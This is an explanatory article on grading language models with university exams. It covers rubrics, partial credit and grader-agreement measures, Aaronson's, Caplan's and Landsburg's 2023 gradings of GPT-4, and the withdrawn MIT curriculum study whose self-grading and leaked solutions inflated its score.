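# University course exams as a test of language models, and how the models' answers are graded

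## How a university exam is graded, and why it appeals as a test for language models

Since the early 2020s, university instructors and AI researchers have given language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same exams and coursework as students. They grade the answers much as they grade students' work, using a worked solution and a points scheme, and report a score or a grade. A large part of the appeal is that most readers know roughly what a bare pass in thermodynamics means for a student. The meaning of the same grade for a language model depends on how exams are ordinarily set and marked.

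### From the question to the grade

An instructor who sets an exam normally writes the questions, a worked solution to each, and a list of the points for each step or criterion. The worked solution is called the *master solution*, or in research papers also the reference, sample or model solution. The list is called the *rubric* or marking scheme. Schott (2018), in *Assessing Examinations*, a guide for teachers at the University of Vienna, gives an example worth three points. Students must explain what nociceptors are, where in the body they occur and how they differ from other sensory receptors. According to the master solution, nociceptors are pain receptors, occur everywhere except in the brain and lungs, and grow more sensitive under repeated stimulation instead of adapting to it. Each part earns one point, but the comparison earns only half a point if the student mentions just adaptation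 or just sensitisation. Relevant extra information can earn a further point, up to the maximum of three.

A student who forgets where nociceptors occur can therefore still get full marks by adding something the question did not ask for, if the grader finds it relevant. Even a rubric this short leaves room for judgement, and Schott notes that criteria are harder to write when students have more freedom in how they answer. Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), who describe an automated grading system modelled on human practice in *Grade Like a Human*, point out that graders also refine a rubric after seeing students' answers, because open questions draw responses that the rubric's author did not foresee. A rubric revised this way fits the mistakes students make, and a language model may well make different ones.

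In Vienna the teacher converts the total into a grade by setting a pass mark, often at "more than 50%" of the points, and dividing the range above it into the remaining grades, in equal or unequal steps. Austrian law and the university's statutes forbid grading students against each other, so the pass mark is a fixed standard. A language model's score therefore has meaning on its own, whereas on a curve its grade would depend on who else sat the exam that year.

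In large courses, teaching assistants do much of the grading. At EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, student assistants who help correct bachelor-level exams must hold at least a bachelor's degree (*Assessment Handbook*, 2025). Grading one long-form exam in a large course takes hundreds of grader-hours, according to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026). Graders also tend to mark the first scripts more strictly than the last, and an average script looks better right after a very poor one. Schott recommends marking one question for all students before moving to the next, which weakens these effects and keeps a good impression of one answer from influencing the mark for another.

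Most universities check exam results in some way, but the check may not include a second judgement of the answers. *Marking Exam Papers* (2021), the James Watt School of Engineering's rules for engineering exams at the University of Glasgow, provides for a second person to check that the marker read every page of each script and added the points correctly. Outside project work, nobody marks the script a second time. Each mark is therefore one person's judgement, and the school has no figure for how much a colleague's mark would have differed.

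### One question, three answers

Suppose a physics exam contains this six-point question. "A 2 kg stone falls from rest from a height of 20 m. Ignoring air resistance and taking g = 10 m/s², find its speed and kinetic energy when it hits the ground." In the master solution, v² = 2gh = 2 × 10 × 20 = 400, so v = 20 m/s, and E = ½mv² = ½ × 2 × 400 = 400 J.

Ana writes exactly that. Ben starts from the right relation but miscalculates 2 × 10 × 20 as 200. He makes no further mistakes and gets a speed of 14.1 m/s and an energy of 200 J. Carla writes that the stone falls 20 m and so lands at 20 m/s, and that 20 × 20 = 400 J. She reaches the correct numbers through two invalid steps. By her rule, a stone that fell 80 m would land at 80 m/s, but it would actually land at 40 m/s.

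| Step | Points | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between speed and height, v² = 2gh | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct speed, from a valid relation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation for kinetic energy, E = ½mv² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy that follows from the speed found, with unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Ben's five points are *partial credit*, which is given for correct steps in an answer that is incomplete or ends in a wrong result. His 200 J is a *follow-on error*, a later step that is wrong only because it builds correctly on an earlier mistake, and the grader deducts points for that mistake only once. The James Watt School of Engineering has the same rule. If a solution contains a minor slip but otherwise appears correct, it receives full marks less a small deduction. A student earns no further marks after a serious conceptual error, or after a slip that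 changes the nature of the problem, such as one that makes an underdamped system look overdamped. Markers do not have to work out a new solution from the student's wrong starting point, and they give no marks for "effort".

A student's score depends on how the rubric is worded. Suppose the instructor had kept the two points for each relation but worded the two one-point lines as "20 m/s" and "400 J", with no condition on how the student got there. A grader ticking off values would have given Carla two points, one for each number, and Ben four, for his relations. A check on the final energy alone would give Carla full marks and Ben none, a known drawback of scoring only final results, as the benchmark Classroom Final Exam does. Another student might begin with the potential energy, mgh = 400 J, and work back from it to the speed. Glasgow's rules give full credit for any correct method unless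 the question prescribes one, but a grader who matches the answer line by line against the rubric will not find v² = 2gh. In *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (2017), over half of the assistants complained that the rubric was too constraining, for instance because it did not let them give partial credit where they wanted to.

The policy on partial credit can even determine whether marks are usable. Habibullah and colleagues studied *automatic graders*, language models that mark answers using the master solution, the rubric or both. They had 17 models with freely downloadable weights grade a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken, first with a neutral instruction and then with a harsh one. The harsh instruction was to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. With this instruction,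 14 of the 17 models differed from the human marks by an average of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of those gave nearly every student zero. When the researchers gave three models only the sentence about partial credit from the harsh instruction, two stopped giving marks. On a second exam, the harsh instruction made ten models worse and seven better, mostly because those seven had been too generous with the neutral instruction.

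### Why exams attract people who test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because a computer only has to compare one letter with another and no one needs a rubric. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), turning an existing exam into a benchmark that a machine can run is mostly a solved problem for multiple choice but is expensive for other kinds of questions. But a letter gives the grader little information. With four options, blind guessing earns a quarter of the points on average, and the grader cannot see the reasoning behind an answer. Open-answer exams ask for that reasoning in writing, so a grader can give partial credit for how far it got.

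Some newer benchmarks, by contrast, consist of questions that specialists write to defeat current models, keeping only those that the models fail. These questions are hard, but selecting them this way guarantees that current models score low. It also favours defective questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. And because no class has sat these questions, it is unknown what a competent student would score on them.

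University exams largely avoid these problems because instructors write them to find out whether students learned the course, and have no motive to select for or against what a language model can do. Several people usually review the questions before the exam. The University of Oxford's *2025-26 Part A Examination in Mathematics* includes a checklist for question setters and criteria for drawing up marking schemes, and in Glasgow an external examiner sees the solutions and their breakdown of marks. When a class then sits the exam, ambiguous questions that the setters missed tend to come to light. Researchers who use such an exam get a master solution and a distribution of points that predate any model's answer, so they cannot adjust the standard to fit the result. They also get a *student baseline*, the scores that students achieved on the same questions.

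Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Human Days to Machine Seconds*, made this case early, with 646 question parts from twelve machine learning finals at MIT, Harvard and Cornell. They argued that a final is a harder test than weekly homework because it spans the whole semester and its parts build on one another. The instructor and graduate assistants who had graded the MIT students also graded the models' answers under the same instructions, giving half the points for any partly correct answer. Over three MIT finals, the students averaged 70.8 out of 100 and the models, from the GPT-3 generation, averaged 63.3. The paper calls this human level, though the models trailed by about two points in two of the semesters and by almost nineteen in the other. Both averages exclude question parts that relied on an image, because the models could not process images. Such parts carried about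 30% of the points across the finals.

An exam can also be new to the model. If the instructor never published it, its questions cannot have been in the model's training data. Drori and colleagues relied on a weaker safeguard, choosing three finals that went online only after the models were trained. But a recent exam can reuse older questions. The spring 2022 final shared three with the fall 2017 final, and the authors put the repeated material at 8.5% of the points.

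Three doubts remain, and the cases from 2023 onwards test each one. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data, can turn a test of problem-solving into a test of recall. Grading may be unreliable, so that a model passes only because of who marked its answers. *Construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure, is uncertain for a model even where an exam works well for students, because a student who solves the exam's problems can usually solve similar ones, but a model may not be able to.

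### Measuring how well graders agree

Doubts about grading can be checked by measuring how well graders agree, but the common measures can give very different results for the same marks. In an invented example, a lenient grader and a strict one mark five scripts on a 20-point question, which takes more than 10 points to pass. The strict grader always gives three points less.

| Script | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
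|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of scripts on which both graders give the same mark, here zero out of five. This is a strict standard on a long scale, because a gap of half a point counts the same as a gap of ten. Researchers therefore often also report the mean absolute difference, the average gap in points regardless of direction, which here is 3.

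*Correlation*, usually Pearson's r, measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together in a straight line. To calculate it, we subtract each grader's average from that grader's marks, multiply the two differences for each script, and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, which gives a result between −1 and 1. The lenient grader's average is 12 and the strict grader's is 9, so both have the same differences: 6, 4, 0, −3 and −7. The products add up to 110 and the divisor is also 110, so r is 1. The constant gap of three points does not affect r, although it determines whether the author of script 3 passes.

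Real marks also show, in a milder form, that graders can agree on ranking while differing on points. In the data of Habibullah and colleagues, pairs of human graders reached a correlation of 0.868 but differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found a similar pattern with automatic graders. The stricter of their two instructions sometimes led to harsh deductions and missed valid partial reasoning, yet it produced the highest correlation with the human totals, 0.58. They treat accurate points and accurate ranking as separate goals.

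*Kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give its general form:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, calculates pₑ as if each grader gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For pass or fail, the two graders agree on four scripts out of five, so pₒ is 0.8. The lenient grader passes 60% and the strict one 40%, so pₑ = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and κ is about 0.62.

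On the full 20-point scale, the same formula gives −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for two graders who rank the scripts identically. *Assessing Learning Outcomes in Middle-Division Classical Mechanics* (2016), a study of a physics test, warns against using Cohen's kappa where graders award partial credit and many scores are possible. The *quadratic weighted* form partly solves this problem by weighting each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two marks. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. In the example, the average squared gap is 9. Pairing every lenient mark with every strict mark gives 53 for chance, so the weighted kappa is 0.83.

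The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers and not from graders. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each mark as a sum: the overall average, the true difference of this answer from that average, the grader's constant bias, and noise. The version for *absolute agreement* is

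ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance of graders' biases + variance of noise)

The version for *consistency* leaves the graders' biases out of the denominator. In the five scripts, the variance between answers is 27.5, the variance of the biases is 4.5, and the noise is zero. Consistency is therefore 1, and absolute agreement is 27.5 / 32, or 0.86. Many researchers regard values above 0.8 as good, so they could report good agreement between graders who gave different marks to every script.

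The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the lenient grader had given 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10, and the strict grader again three points less for each answer, the variance between answers would fall to 2.5 and absolute agreement to 0.36, even though the graders behaved as before. Students' scores usually spread widely over the scale, while several strong models may all score near the top, so an ICC from one group does not apply to the other. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both the consistency and the absolute-agreement ICC whenever graders have biases, because a consistency value well above the absolute one is a sign that one grader is stricter than another.

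## Three professors grade GPT-4 on their own exams, 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a month three professors had posted its marks on their own exams. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave it a B in quantum computing. The economist Bryan Caplan gave it an A in labour economics, and another economist, Steven Landsburg, gave it 4 points out of 90. These were some of the first exam results for GPT-4. They came without any measure of grader agreement, but all three professors published the questions, answers and marks on their blogs, and many readers checked the grading.

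### A B in quantum computing

In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on the 2019 final from his honours course on quantum information. Justin Yirka, a doctoral student of his who had been head teaching assistant several times, graded the answers as he would a student's, and Aaronson added notes. Aaronson was on leave that year at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.

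GPT-4 received the questions in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to type formulas, and handled circuit diagrams as code or English descriptions. Aaronson opened a new chat for each of the seven problems, pasted in the parts one by one, and graded the first answer to each. Everything the model wrote counted as part of its answer, so it had no scratch paper. The students had three hours and four pages of handwritten notes.

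The choice of exam also controlled for contamination, since as far as Aaronson knew, nobody had ever posted it on the public internet. Readers pointed out that students might have discussed the questions online after the exam, that Aaronson's lecture notes had been on the web since at least 2018, and that other professors set similar problems. Aaronson asked anyone who found an earlier copy of a question to tell him. He also doubted that similar problems should count as contamination, since nobody disqualifies a mathematics olympiad winner for having practised on thousands of old problems. A model can't recall the solutions to an unpublished exam, but its answers still don't establish how far it has gone beyond the standard exercises of the subject.

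GPT-4 scored 69 points on Aaronson's final exam, corrected from 73. The exam had 100 regular points and 20 for extra credit. The students averaged 74.4, and the highest score was 108. That average overstates how well the full class would have done, because many struggling students had dropped the course before the final. The B that Aaronson gave GPT-4 is an estimate, since letter grades in his course depend on more than the final.

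| Problem | Ordinary points | Extra credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. True/false | 17 of 20 | none offered |
| 2. Short answers on a two-qubit state and other topics | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 |
| 3. Shor's factoring algorithm | 7 of 10 | none offered |
| 4. Hamiltonians | 6 of 12 | none offered |
| 5. Quantum sampling and graphs | 17 of 18 | 2 of 5 |
| 6. Quantum communication | 2 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| 7. The k-SUM problem | 5 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
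| Total | 61 of 100 | 8 of 20 |

Aaronson found GPT-4 strongest on true/false and conceptual questions, which many students find hardest. It was weakest on calculations, where it often chose the right calculation but made mistakes carrying it out. He called this pattern wildly uncommon among people. GPT-4 earned 85% of the points for true/false questions but only 55% of the other ordinary points, so its total depends heavily on the mix of questions.

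For the true/false questions, Yirka and Aaronson graded only the choice of true or false, as they did for students. In one case GPT-4 correctly marked a statement about the Bell inequality as true and received credit, although it justified the answer with the unrelated theorem that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. On another question, about error correction, the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney argued that the official answer was wrong. Aaronson defended it but conceded that the wording was unclear, and said he would change it before using the question again. The ambiguity had not been fixed when a class took the exam in 2019.

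One part of problem 2 asked for a circuit that prepares a given state, or for a description if the model could not draw. GPT-4's description was wrong, and Yirka gave it 1 point out of 5, which he considered lenient. Aaronson then tried other instructions. With no special instruction about drawing, the model gave an explanation that he judged correct apart from one minor error. He kept the mark for the first answer, which was fair because students cannot submit several answers and have the professor count the best. Still, three or four points probably depended on one sentence in the prompt.

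### Regrading problem 2

The correction from 73 to 69 concerns the first part of the same problem, and the mathematics is short enough to follow in full. The problem starts from this state of two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits:

|ψ⟩ = (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩) / √3

Measuring both qubits gives 00, 01 or 10, each with probability 1/3. The task in part (a) is to find the *reduced density matrix* of the second qubit, a 2 × 2 table that gives the outcome probabilities for any measurement on that qubit alone. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of 0 and 1, which are 2/3 and 1/3 because the second qubit is 0 in two of the three equally likely outcomes.

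For the other two entries, we take pairs of outcomes that differ only in the second qubit, multiply their coefficients in the state, and add up the products. The pair 00 and 01 gives 1/√3 × 1/√3 = 1/3. The pair 10 and 11 gives zero, because 11 does not occur in the state. Written row by row, the correct answer and GPT-4's answer are:

Correct: 1/3 × [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

GPT-4: 1/3 × [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

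Only the last entry differs, but it makes the matrix impossible. The sum of the diagonal, called the *trace*, is 4/3, so the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1 would add up to 133%. GPT-4 made its first mistake in the first step, when it wrote the matrix for both qubits together and gave the outcome 11 a probability of 1/3. It made a second mistake when it reduced that matrix to one qubit. A correct reduction of the wrong matrix would have given 1/3 × [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

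Yirka gave the answer 5 points out of 5. Three readers objected in the comments, and Aaronson cut the mark to 1 point, which was for identifying what kind of calculation to do.

Part (b) asks for the entanglement entropy of the state, which follows from the eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ of the matrix in part (a):

S = −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + λ₂ log₂ λ₂)

GPT-4 started from a wrong matrix, so its wrong result here might be a follow-on error. To check, we calculate the correct result for that matrix.

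| | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matrix | 0.873 and 0.127 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4's matrix, calculated correctly | 1 and 1/3 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's answer | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.92 |

GPT-4's eigenvalues are wrong even for its own matrix, so part (b) contains a new mistake. Yirka's mark of 2 out of 5, for reasonable work and the correct entropy formula, is fair. One reader thought the model might deserve more, because the true eigenvalues of its matrix sum to 4/3 instead of 1, which could have caused the mistake. But a student who noticed that total should have gone back to part (a).

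Yirka could have caught his oversight from his own notes. For part (b) he listed the correct eigenvalues as 1/2 ± √5/6, which are those of the correct matrix, not the one he had just given full marks. Graders can easily miss such a contradiction when they mark one part at a time, as Schott's advice on marking by question encourages.

In Problem 3, GPT-4 made an error that carried over into a later part. It had to find the period after which the remainders repeat when successive powers of 2 are divided by 105, and it answered 24 instead of 12. In the later part, it had to give the possible results of a measurement, which are the multiples of 60,000 divided by the period. Because it used 24, GPT-4 gave multiples of 2,500 instead of 5,000, and Yirka awarded the full 3 points.

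Elsewhere his partial credit followed no single rule. He gave a point for "very significant effort" on an incorrect Hamiltonian, which Glasgow's engineering rules would forbid. He gave no points for the next part, though he remarked that the question was a bit harsh about carrying credit through.

At least one other full mark is doubtful. In problem 5, GPT-4 reached the correct probability of 1/2 by wrongly stating that a quarter of 2² is one half. Two readers noticed that its errors had cancelled out. Yirka and Aaronson had both approved the answer, and it kept its 5 points. At Yirka's suggestion, Aaronson also showed GPT-4 the graders' comments on problem 2 and asked whether it wanted to contest any marks. It asked for three more points, including one for attempting the circuit.

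### From a D to an A in three months

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, had already tested ChatGPT on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. He thought the excitement about AI was overdone and made a public bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett would win $500 if, by the end of January 2029, an AI earned an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan would grade the exams, and the AI could take each one only once. Barnett could appeal to another economist if he thought a question or a mark was unfair.

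Three months later a reader ran the same midterm through GPT-4. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, which would have placed it fourth in the class. He had expected a C that year and perhaps a B in three years. The bet covered six exams, so this one could not settle it. Caplan did not concede, but he put his remaining chance of winning at 10–15%. Every point he gave the model brought him closer to losing, so leniency probably doesn't explain the A.

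Contamination was more plausible. Caplan had blogged about the exam in January, and he first thought the post had entered the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him that the model had no new data. The exam also favoured a model trained on a lot of text, because two of its eight questions asked what a named economist had argued. GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 on both. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, replaced those two marks with the average of the other true/false questions and got a score of 63.5, still above the 60 needed for an A.

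Caplan then repeated the test with an exam for a new course on economic problems and public policies, for which he had given no earlier exams. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and that an A began at 50. One question asked how large a population must be before strict measures against a pandemic do more harm than good. In the question, the measures save 800,000 years of life but reduce everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, so the threshold is 800,000 / 0.01, or 80 million people. GPT-4 answered this question perfectly.

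The new exam addressed Caplan's worry about his blog post, but GPT-4 may well have seen some of the exam's readings in training. One question asked for the argument of an essay by Caplan, and another asked for two researchers' findings on poverty. The students had presumably read these texts too, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but such questions test reading as much as economic reasoning.

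Some marks also depended on agreeing with the professor. GPT-4 lost 5 of 15 points on a question about whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to give money where it does the most good, should fund a universal basic income or an experiment with one. Caplan deducted the points partly because GPT-4 missed what he considered the real purpose of an experiment, which was to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that this penalized GPT-4 for a political disagreement. The complaint has some force, though full marks on that question would only have given GPT-4 a higher A.

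### Four points out of ninety

Landsburg gave ChatGPT nine 10-point questions from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester, and a reader with a subscription then gave them to GPT-4. He reported the results in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) on his blog, The Big Questions. ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4. He said in the comments that the median for his students was around 75%.

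One question shows how he designs an exam. A monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. You would enjoy both fruits equally. Which should you buy if you care about the gain to society?

GPT-4 chose the pear. It explained that competitive firms produce until price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, whereas monopolists restrict output and charge more, which leaves society worse off. This explanation is standard textbook economics, but the answer is wrong. Since a monopolist's price is above marginal cost and both fruits sell for the same price, the apple must cost less to produce.

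Suppose a pear and an apple each sell for $1, the pear costs $1 to produce and the apple 60 cents, and eating either is worth $1.20 to you. Society gains 20 cents from the pear and 60 cents from the apple. You gain 20 cents in both cases, and the other 40 cents from the apple are the monopolist's profit, which also counts as a gain to society. The harm of monopoly is that people buy too few apples, so buying one more helps.

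This question is meant to fail students who have only memorised that monopoly is bad. Students could more often earn marks on Caplan's midterm by giving the standard account, but GPT-4 also did badly where the midterm required a step beyond it. Its lowest mark from Caplan, 3 out of 10, was for denying that mechanics' wages must rise when licensing reduces their supply and demand does not fall. The two economists found a similar weakness, and nearly all of Landsburg's exam tested for it.

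They also awarded points differently. When asked whether cashews could be a Giffen good for a certain consumer (a good she buys more of when its price rises), GPT-4 concluded that they were not. Landsburg agreed but gave zero because the model had offered no valid argument. Caplan gives 2 points out of 10 for a correct true/false verdict alone, and Aaronson gives full credit. But Landsburg's strict marking explains only a small part of GPT-4's low score of 4 out of 90. Besides the cashew question, GPT-4 reached the right conclusion on only one part of one other question, so even a grader who checked only final answers would have failed it.

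Landsburg gave no points for knowledge that students should bring to the course and deducted none for arithmetic. In one question, the owner of an amusement park wants to know the value of a fence that would make it possible to charge admission. GPT-4 got 2 points for seeing that an admission fee can capture the *consumer surplus*, the difference between what the rides are worth to visitors and what they pay for them. It missed the main point, that the owner would then cut ticket prices to enlarge this surplus. With that price cut, the fence is worth about $2.16, but GPT-4 answered $216.61. Landsburg called its calculation of the profit without a fence fine, but the correct profit is $45.45, not $43.44, and GPT-4's own formula gives about $4. None of this affected the score, because he was grading only the economics.

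Landsburg's answer key also had errors. One question describes a town where 20 families rent houses, and asks how many will leave if the grocery stores merge into a monopoly. Landsburg answered 4, assuming a monopoly price of $4, which costs each family $20 in consumer surplus. Readers commenting on *GPT-4 Fails Economics* showed that the price should be $7.50. One of them also noticed that he had subtracted the $20 from the number of families wanting a house instead of from the rent each is willing to pay. With that correction alone, 16 families leave. Landsburg accepted both points. With both corrections, each family loses about $45, which is more than the highest rent any of them would pay, $25, so all 20 leave.

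GPT-4 had claimed that the question lacked the information needed for an answer, so it deserved no credit either way. But anyone checking a better model's correct solution against the official answer of 4 would have marked it wrong. Landsburg had introduced some of these problems when he replaced the graphs in the students' exam with equations that the model could read. He also left out an assumption in each of two questions. He noted that in an exam room, a bright student usually raises a hand when something is missing. The students' median of 75% therefore comes from a slightly different exam. They had also spent a term on his homework, which he said teaches them to avoid readings that make a question trivial.

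A reader then got GPT-4 to choose the apple, twice in a row. The reader told the model to answer as Landsburg, to consider only this one purchase instead of market structures in general, and to calculate step by step. Landsburg first suspected that GPT-4 had found the solution on his blog, but the reader had not given it web access. So GPT-4 could do the calculation once the prompt indicated which one the question called for, but it had failed to recognise this unaided.

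Later models did no better for at least a year. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024) put two of his questions to what many then considered the leading model. In this version the monopolist sold the pears, and Claude recommended the apple, for much the same reasons as GPT-4. It also failed a question about the cost of airport noise. It reached the right answers only after several rounds of leading questions. In *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught* (August 2024), Landsburg wrote that most of his second-year students could solve the fruit problem but the latest version of ChatGPT could not.

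These failures provide little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, and the same questions are no longer a reliable test. The fruit problem and its solution have been online since April 2023, and so have Aaronson's exam and its grading notes. A model that answers the questions correctly today may have worked out the answers or may have learned them from the blogs. A professor who publishes an exam so that others can check the grading loses control over whether models have seen the questions, and must write a new exam for the next model. Aaronson offered to do this with his December 2023 final, withholding the model's results until the students had taken it.

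### A second attempt and a second grader

In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett also gave GPT-4 Caplan's midterm, once and without hints, and graded the answers himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He warned that he was not an economics professor, and he stood to win the bet if models did well.

| Question | Points available | Caplan | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power cuts and labour demand | 10 | 6 | 10 |
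| 2. Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 3. Licensing of mechanics | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Landsburg on immigration | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5. Credit markets and education | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 6. IQ and the return to college | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 7. Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 8. Trade in steel and meals | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 66 |

The totals are only 7 points apart, and both are A's. The gaps on individual questions add up to 31 points, but they mostly cancel because Barnett was more generous on the true/false questions and harsher on the long ones. Some of the gaps come from differences in GPT-4's answers. On question 5, it answered "false" in Caplan's version and "true", the correct answer, in Barnett's. On question 8, GPT-4 made the same argument with the same figures in both versions, comparing 7 units of steel and 2 meals with 4 units and 2.5 meals,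 so the 6-point difference must come almost entirely from the graders.

A correct answer on a second attempt can also mislead. Several of Aaronson's readers suspected that GPT-4 lost true/false points because it gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. He repeated one question it had missed, whether only two matrices of a certain kind exist, and asked for the reasoning first. GPT-4 now correctly answered "true". He then changed the statement to say that only one such matrix exists, which is false, and GPT-4 gave a similarly long argument and again answered "true".

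A single mark is better evidence of a large difference than of a small one. GPT-4 finished 5.4 points below Aaronson's class average, and correcting one part of one problem had moved its total by 4. The gap is too small to tell whether GPT-4 did worse than a typical student who stayed to the end of the course. The rise from 31 to 73 on Caplan's midterm is stronger evidence. Caplan graded the same questions both times, so his strictness has little effect on the comparison, and the 42-point rise is six times the gap between his total for GPT-4 and Barnett's.

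GPT-4's score of 4 out of 90 on Landsburg's exam is just as hard to explain by grading alone, but it covers only one kind of question, asked without a hint. Together with Caplan's A, it shows that a grade in economics can depend more on who wrote the exam than on who marked it.

All three professors' graders knew they were marking a machine's answers. One of Aaronson's readers proposed copying the model's answers out by hand and mixing them in with the students' exams. This would also show whether the model gains from never leaving a question blank. A student who is stumped or out of time may write nothing and get no points, while GPT-4 always wrote something that a grader could give a point for.

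## The withdrawn claim that GPT-4 could complete MIT's curriculum

Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had solved every question in a test drawn from the courses MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The paper appeared in June 2023, about two months after the three professors had posted their marks. The claim spread quickly on Twitter, and within days three MIT students published a detailed critique. Iddo Drori, the author who had posted the paper, withdrew it on 24 June, nine days after its release.

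In Drori's earlier study of machine learning finals, the people who had graded the MIT students also graded the models. In the withdrawn study, GPT-4 both answered the questions and graded the answers. The program that chose GPT-4's prompts had the master solutions, and this caused most of the study's flaws.

### How the score reached 100%

Zhang and colleagues collected 4,550 questions with solutions from the problem sets, midterms and finals of 30 courses, counting each part of a longer question separately. They drew a test set of 288 at random from the questions that had a solution and no image.

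GPT-4 first answered each question without any examples, a method called *zero-shot*. GPT-4 then graded the answer from 0 to 5, given the question and the master solution. If the answer scored below 5, the program next tried *few-shot* prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt. It chose the examples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The prompt included the three questions in the dataset whose embeddings were closest to the test question's, along with their master solutions.

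The next prompt used the same examples but also asked for step-by-step reasoning, known as *chain of thought*. The program then asked GPT-4 to criticise and improve its last answer. Finally, it repeated the procedure with GPT-4 in the role of different experts on the subject.

| Method | Reported solve rate | Questions solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 90% | 259 of 288 |
| Worked examples added | 93% | 268 |
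| Chain of thought added | 95% | 274 |
| Self-critique added | 97% | 279 |
| Experts added | 100% | 288 |

The score in this table could not go down, because Zhang and colleagues applied each new method only to questions that GPT-4 had not yet solved. If self-critique would have led GPT-4 to change a right answer to a wrong one, the score would not show it. They took the rising score as evidence that the methods improve performance, but asking the same questions again would probably have raised it too.

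The paper's code allowed up to 15 graded attempts at a question. As the Chinese technology site 新智元 reported in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), the program went through three experts. For each, it tried up to three prompts and then, if none had worked, up to two rounds of criticism. The grader marked every answer, and a correct one ended the attempts with that expert.

### What the three students found

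Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, all EECS seniors at MIT, came across the paper on the morning of 16 June and doubted the dataset within two hours. They found at least ten of the 288 test questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One, about the weights of two disks, was a variation on a "problem 2" that was missing. Another required an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and one was a statement with no question in it. Without lucky guesses, a solver could get at most 278 questions right, or 96.5%, so GPT-4's perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong in the prompts or the grading.

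Another 14 questions were duplicates, either identical to another test question or different by only a few characters. In a test set this is a small flaw, because it only means that some questions count twice. It matters much more when a program searches for the most similar question to use as an example. The full dataset was almost 16 times as large as the test set, so a test question was more likely to have a duplicate there than among the other 287 test questions. If it did, the search would find it, and the prompt would then contain the duplicate's master solution.

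The students measured the overlap with a short script. For each test question, it found the longest stretch of text shared with each of the three examples and divided the length of that stretch by the length of the shorter question. A value of 1 means that one question contains all of the other. Many test questions had an identical or nearly identical example, and Chowdhuri and colleagues compared GPT-4 to a student "who was fed the answers to a test right before taking it". Their measure can overstate how much the examples helped, since two parts of a long question may share an introduction but ask different things. Even then, the solution to one part may contain a result that the other part needs.

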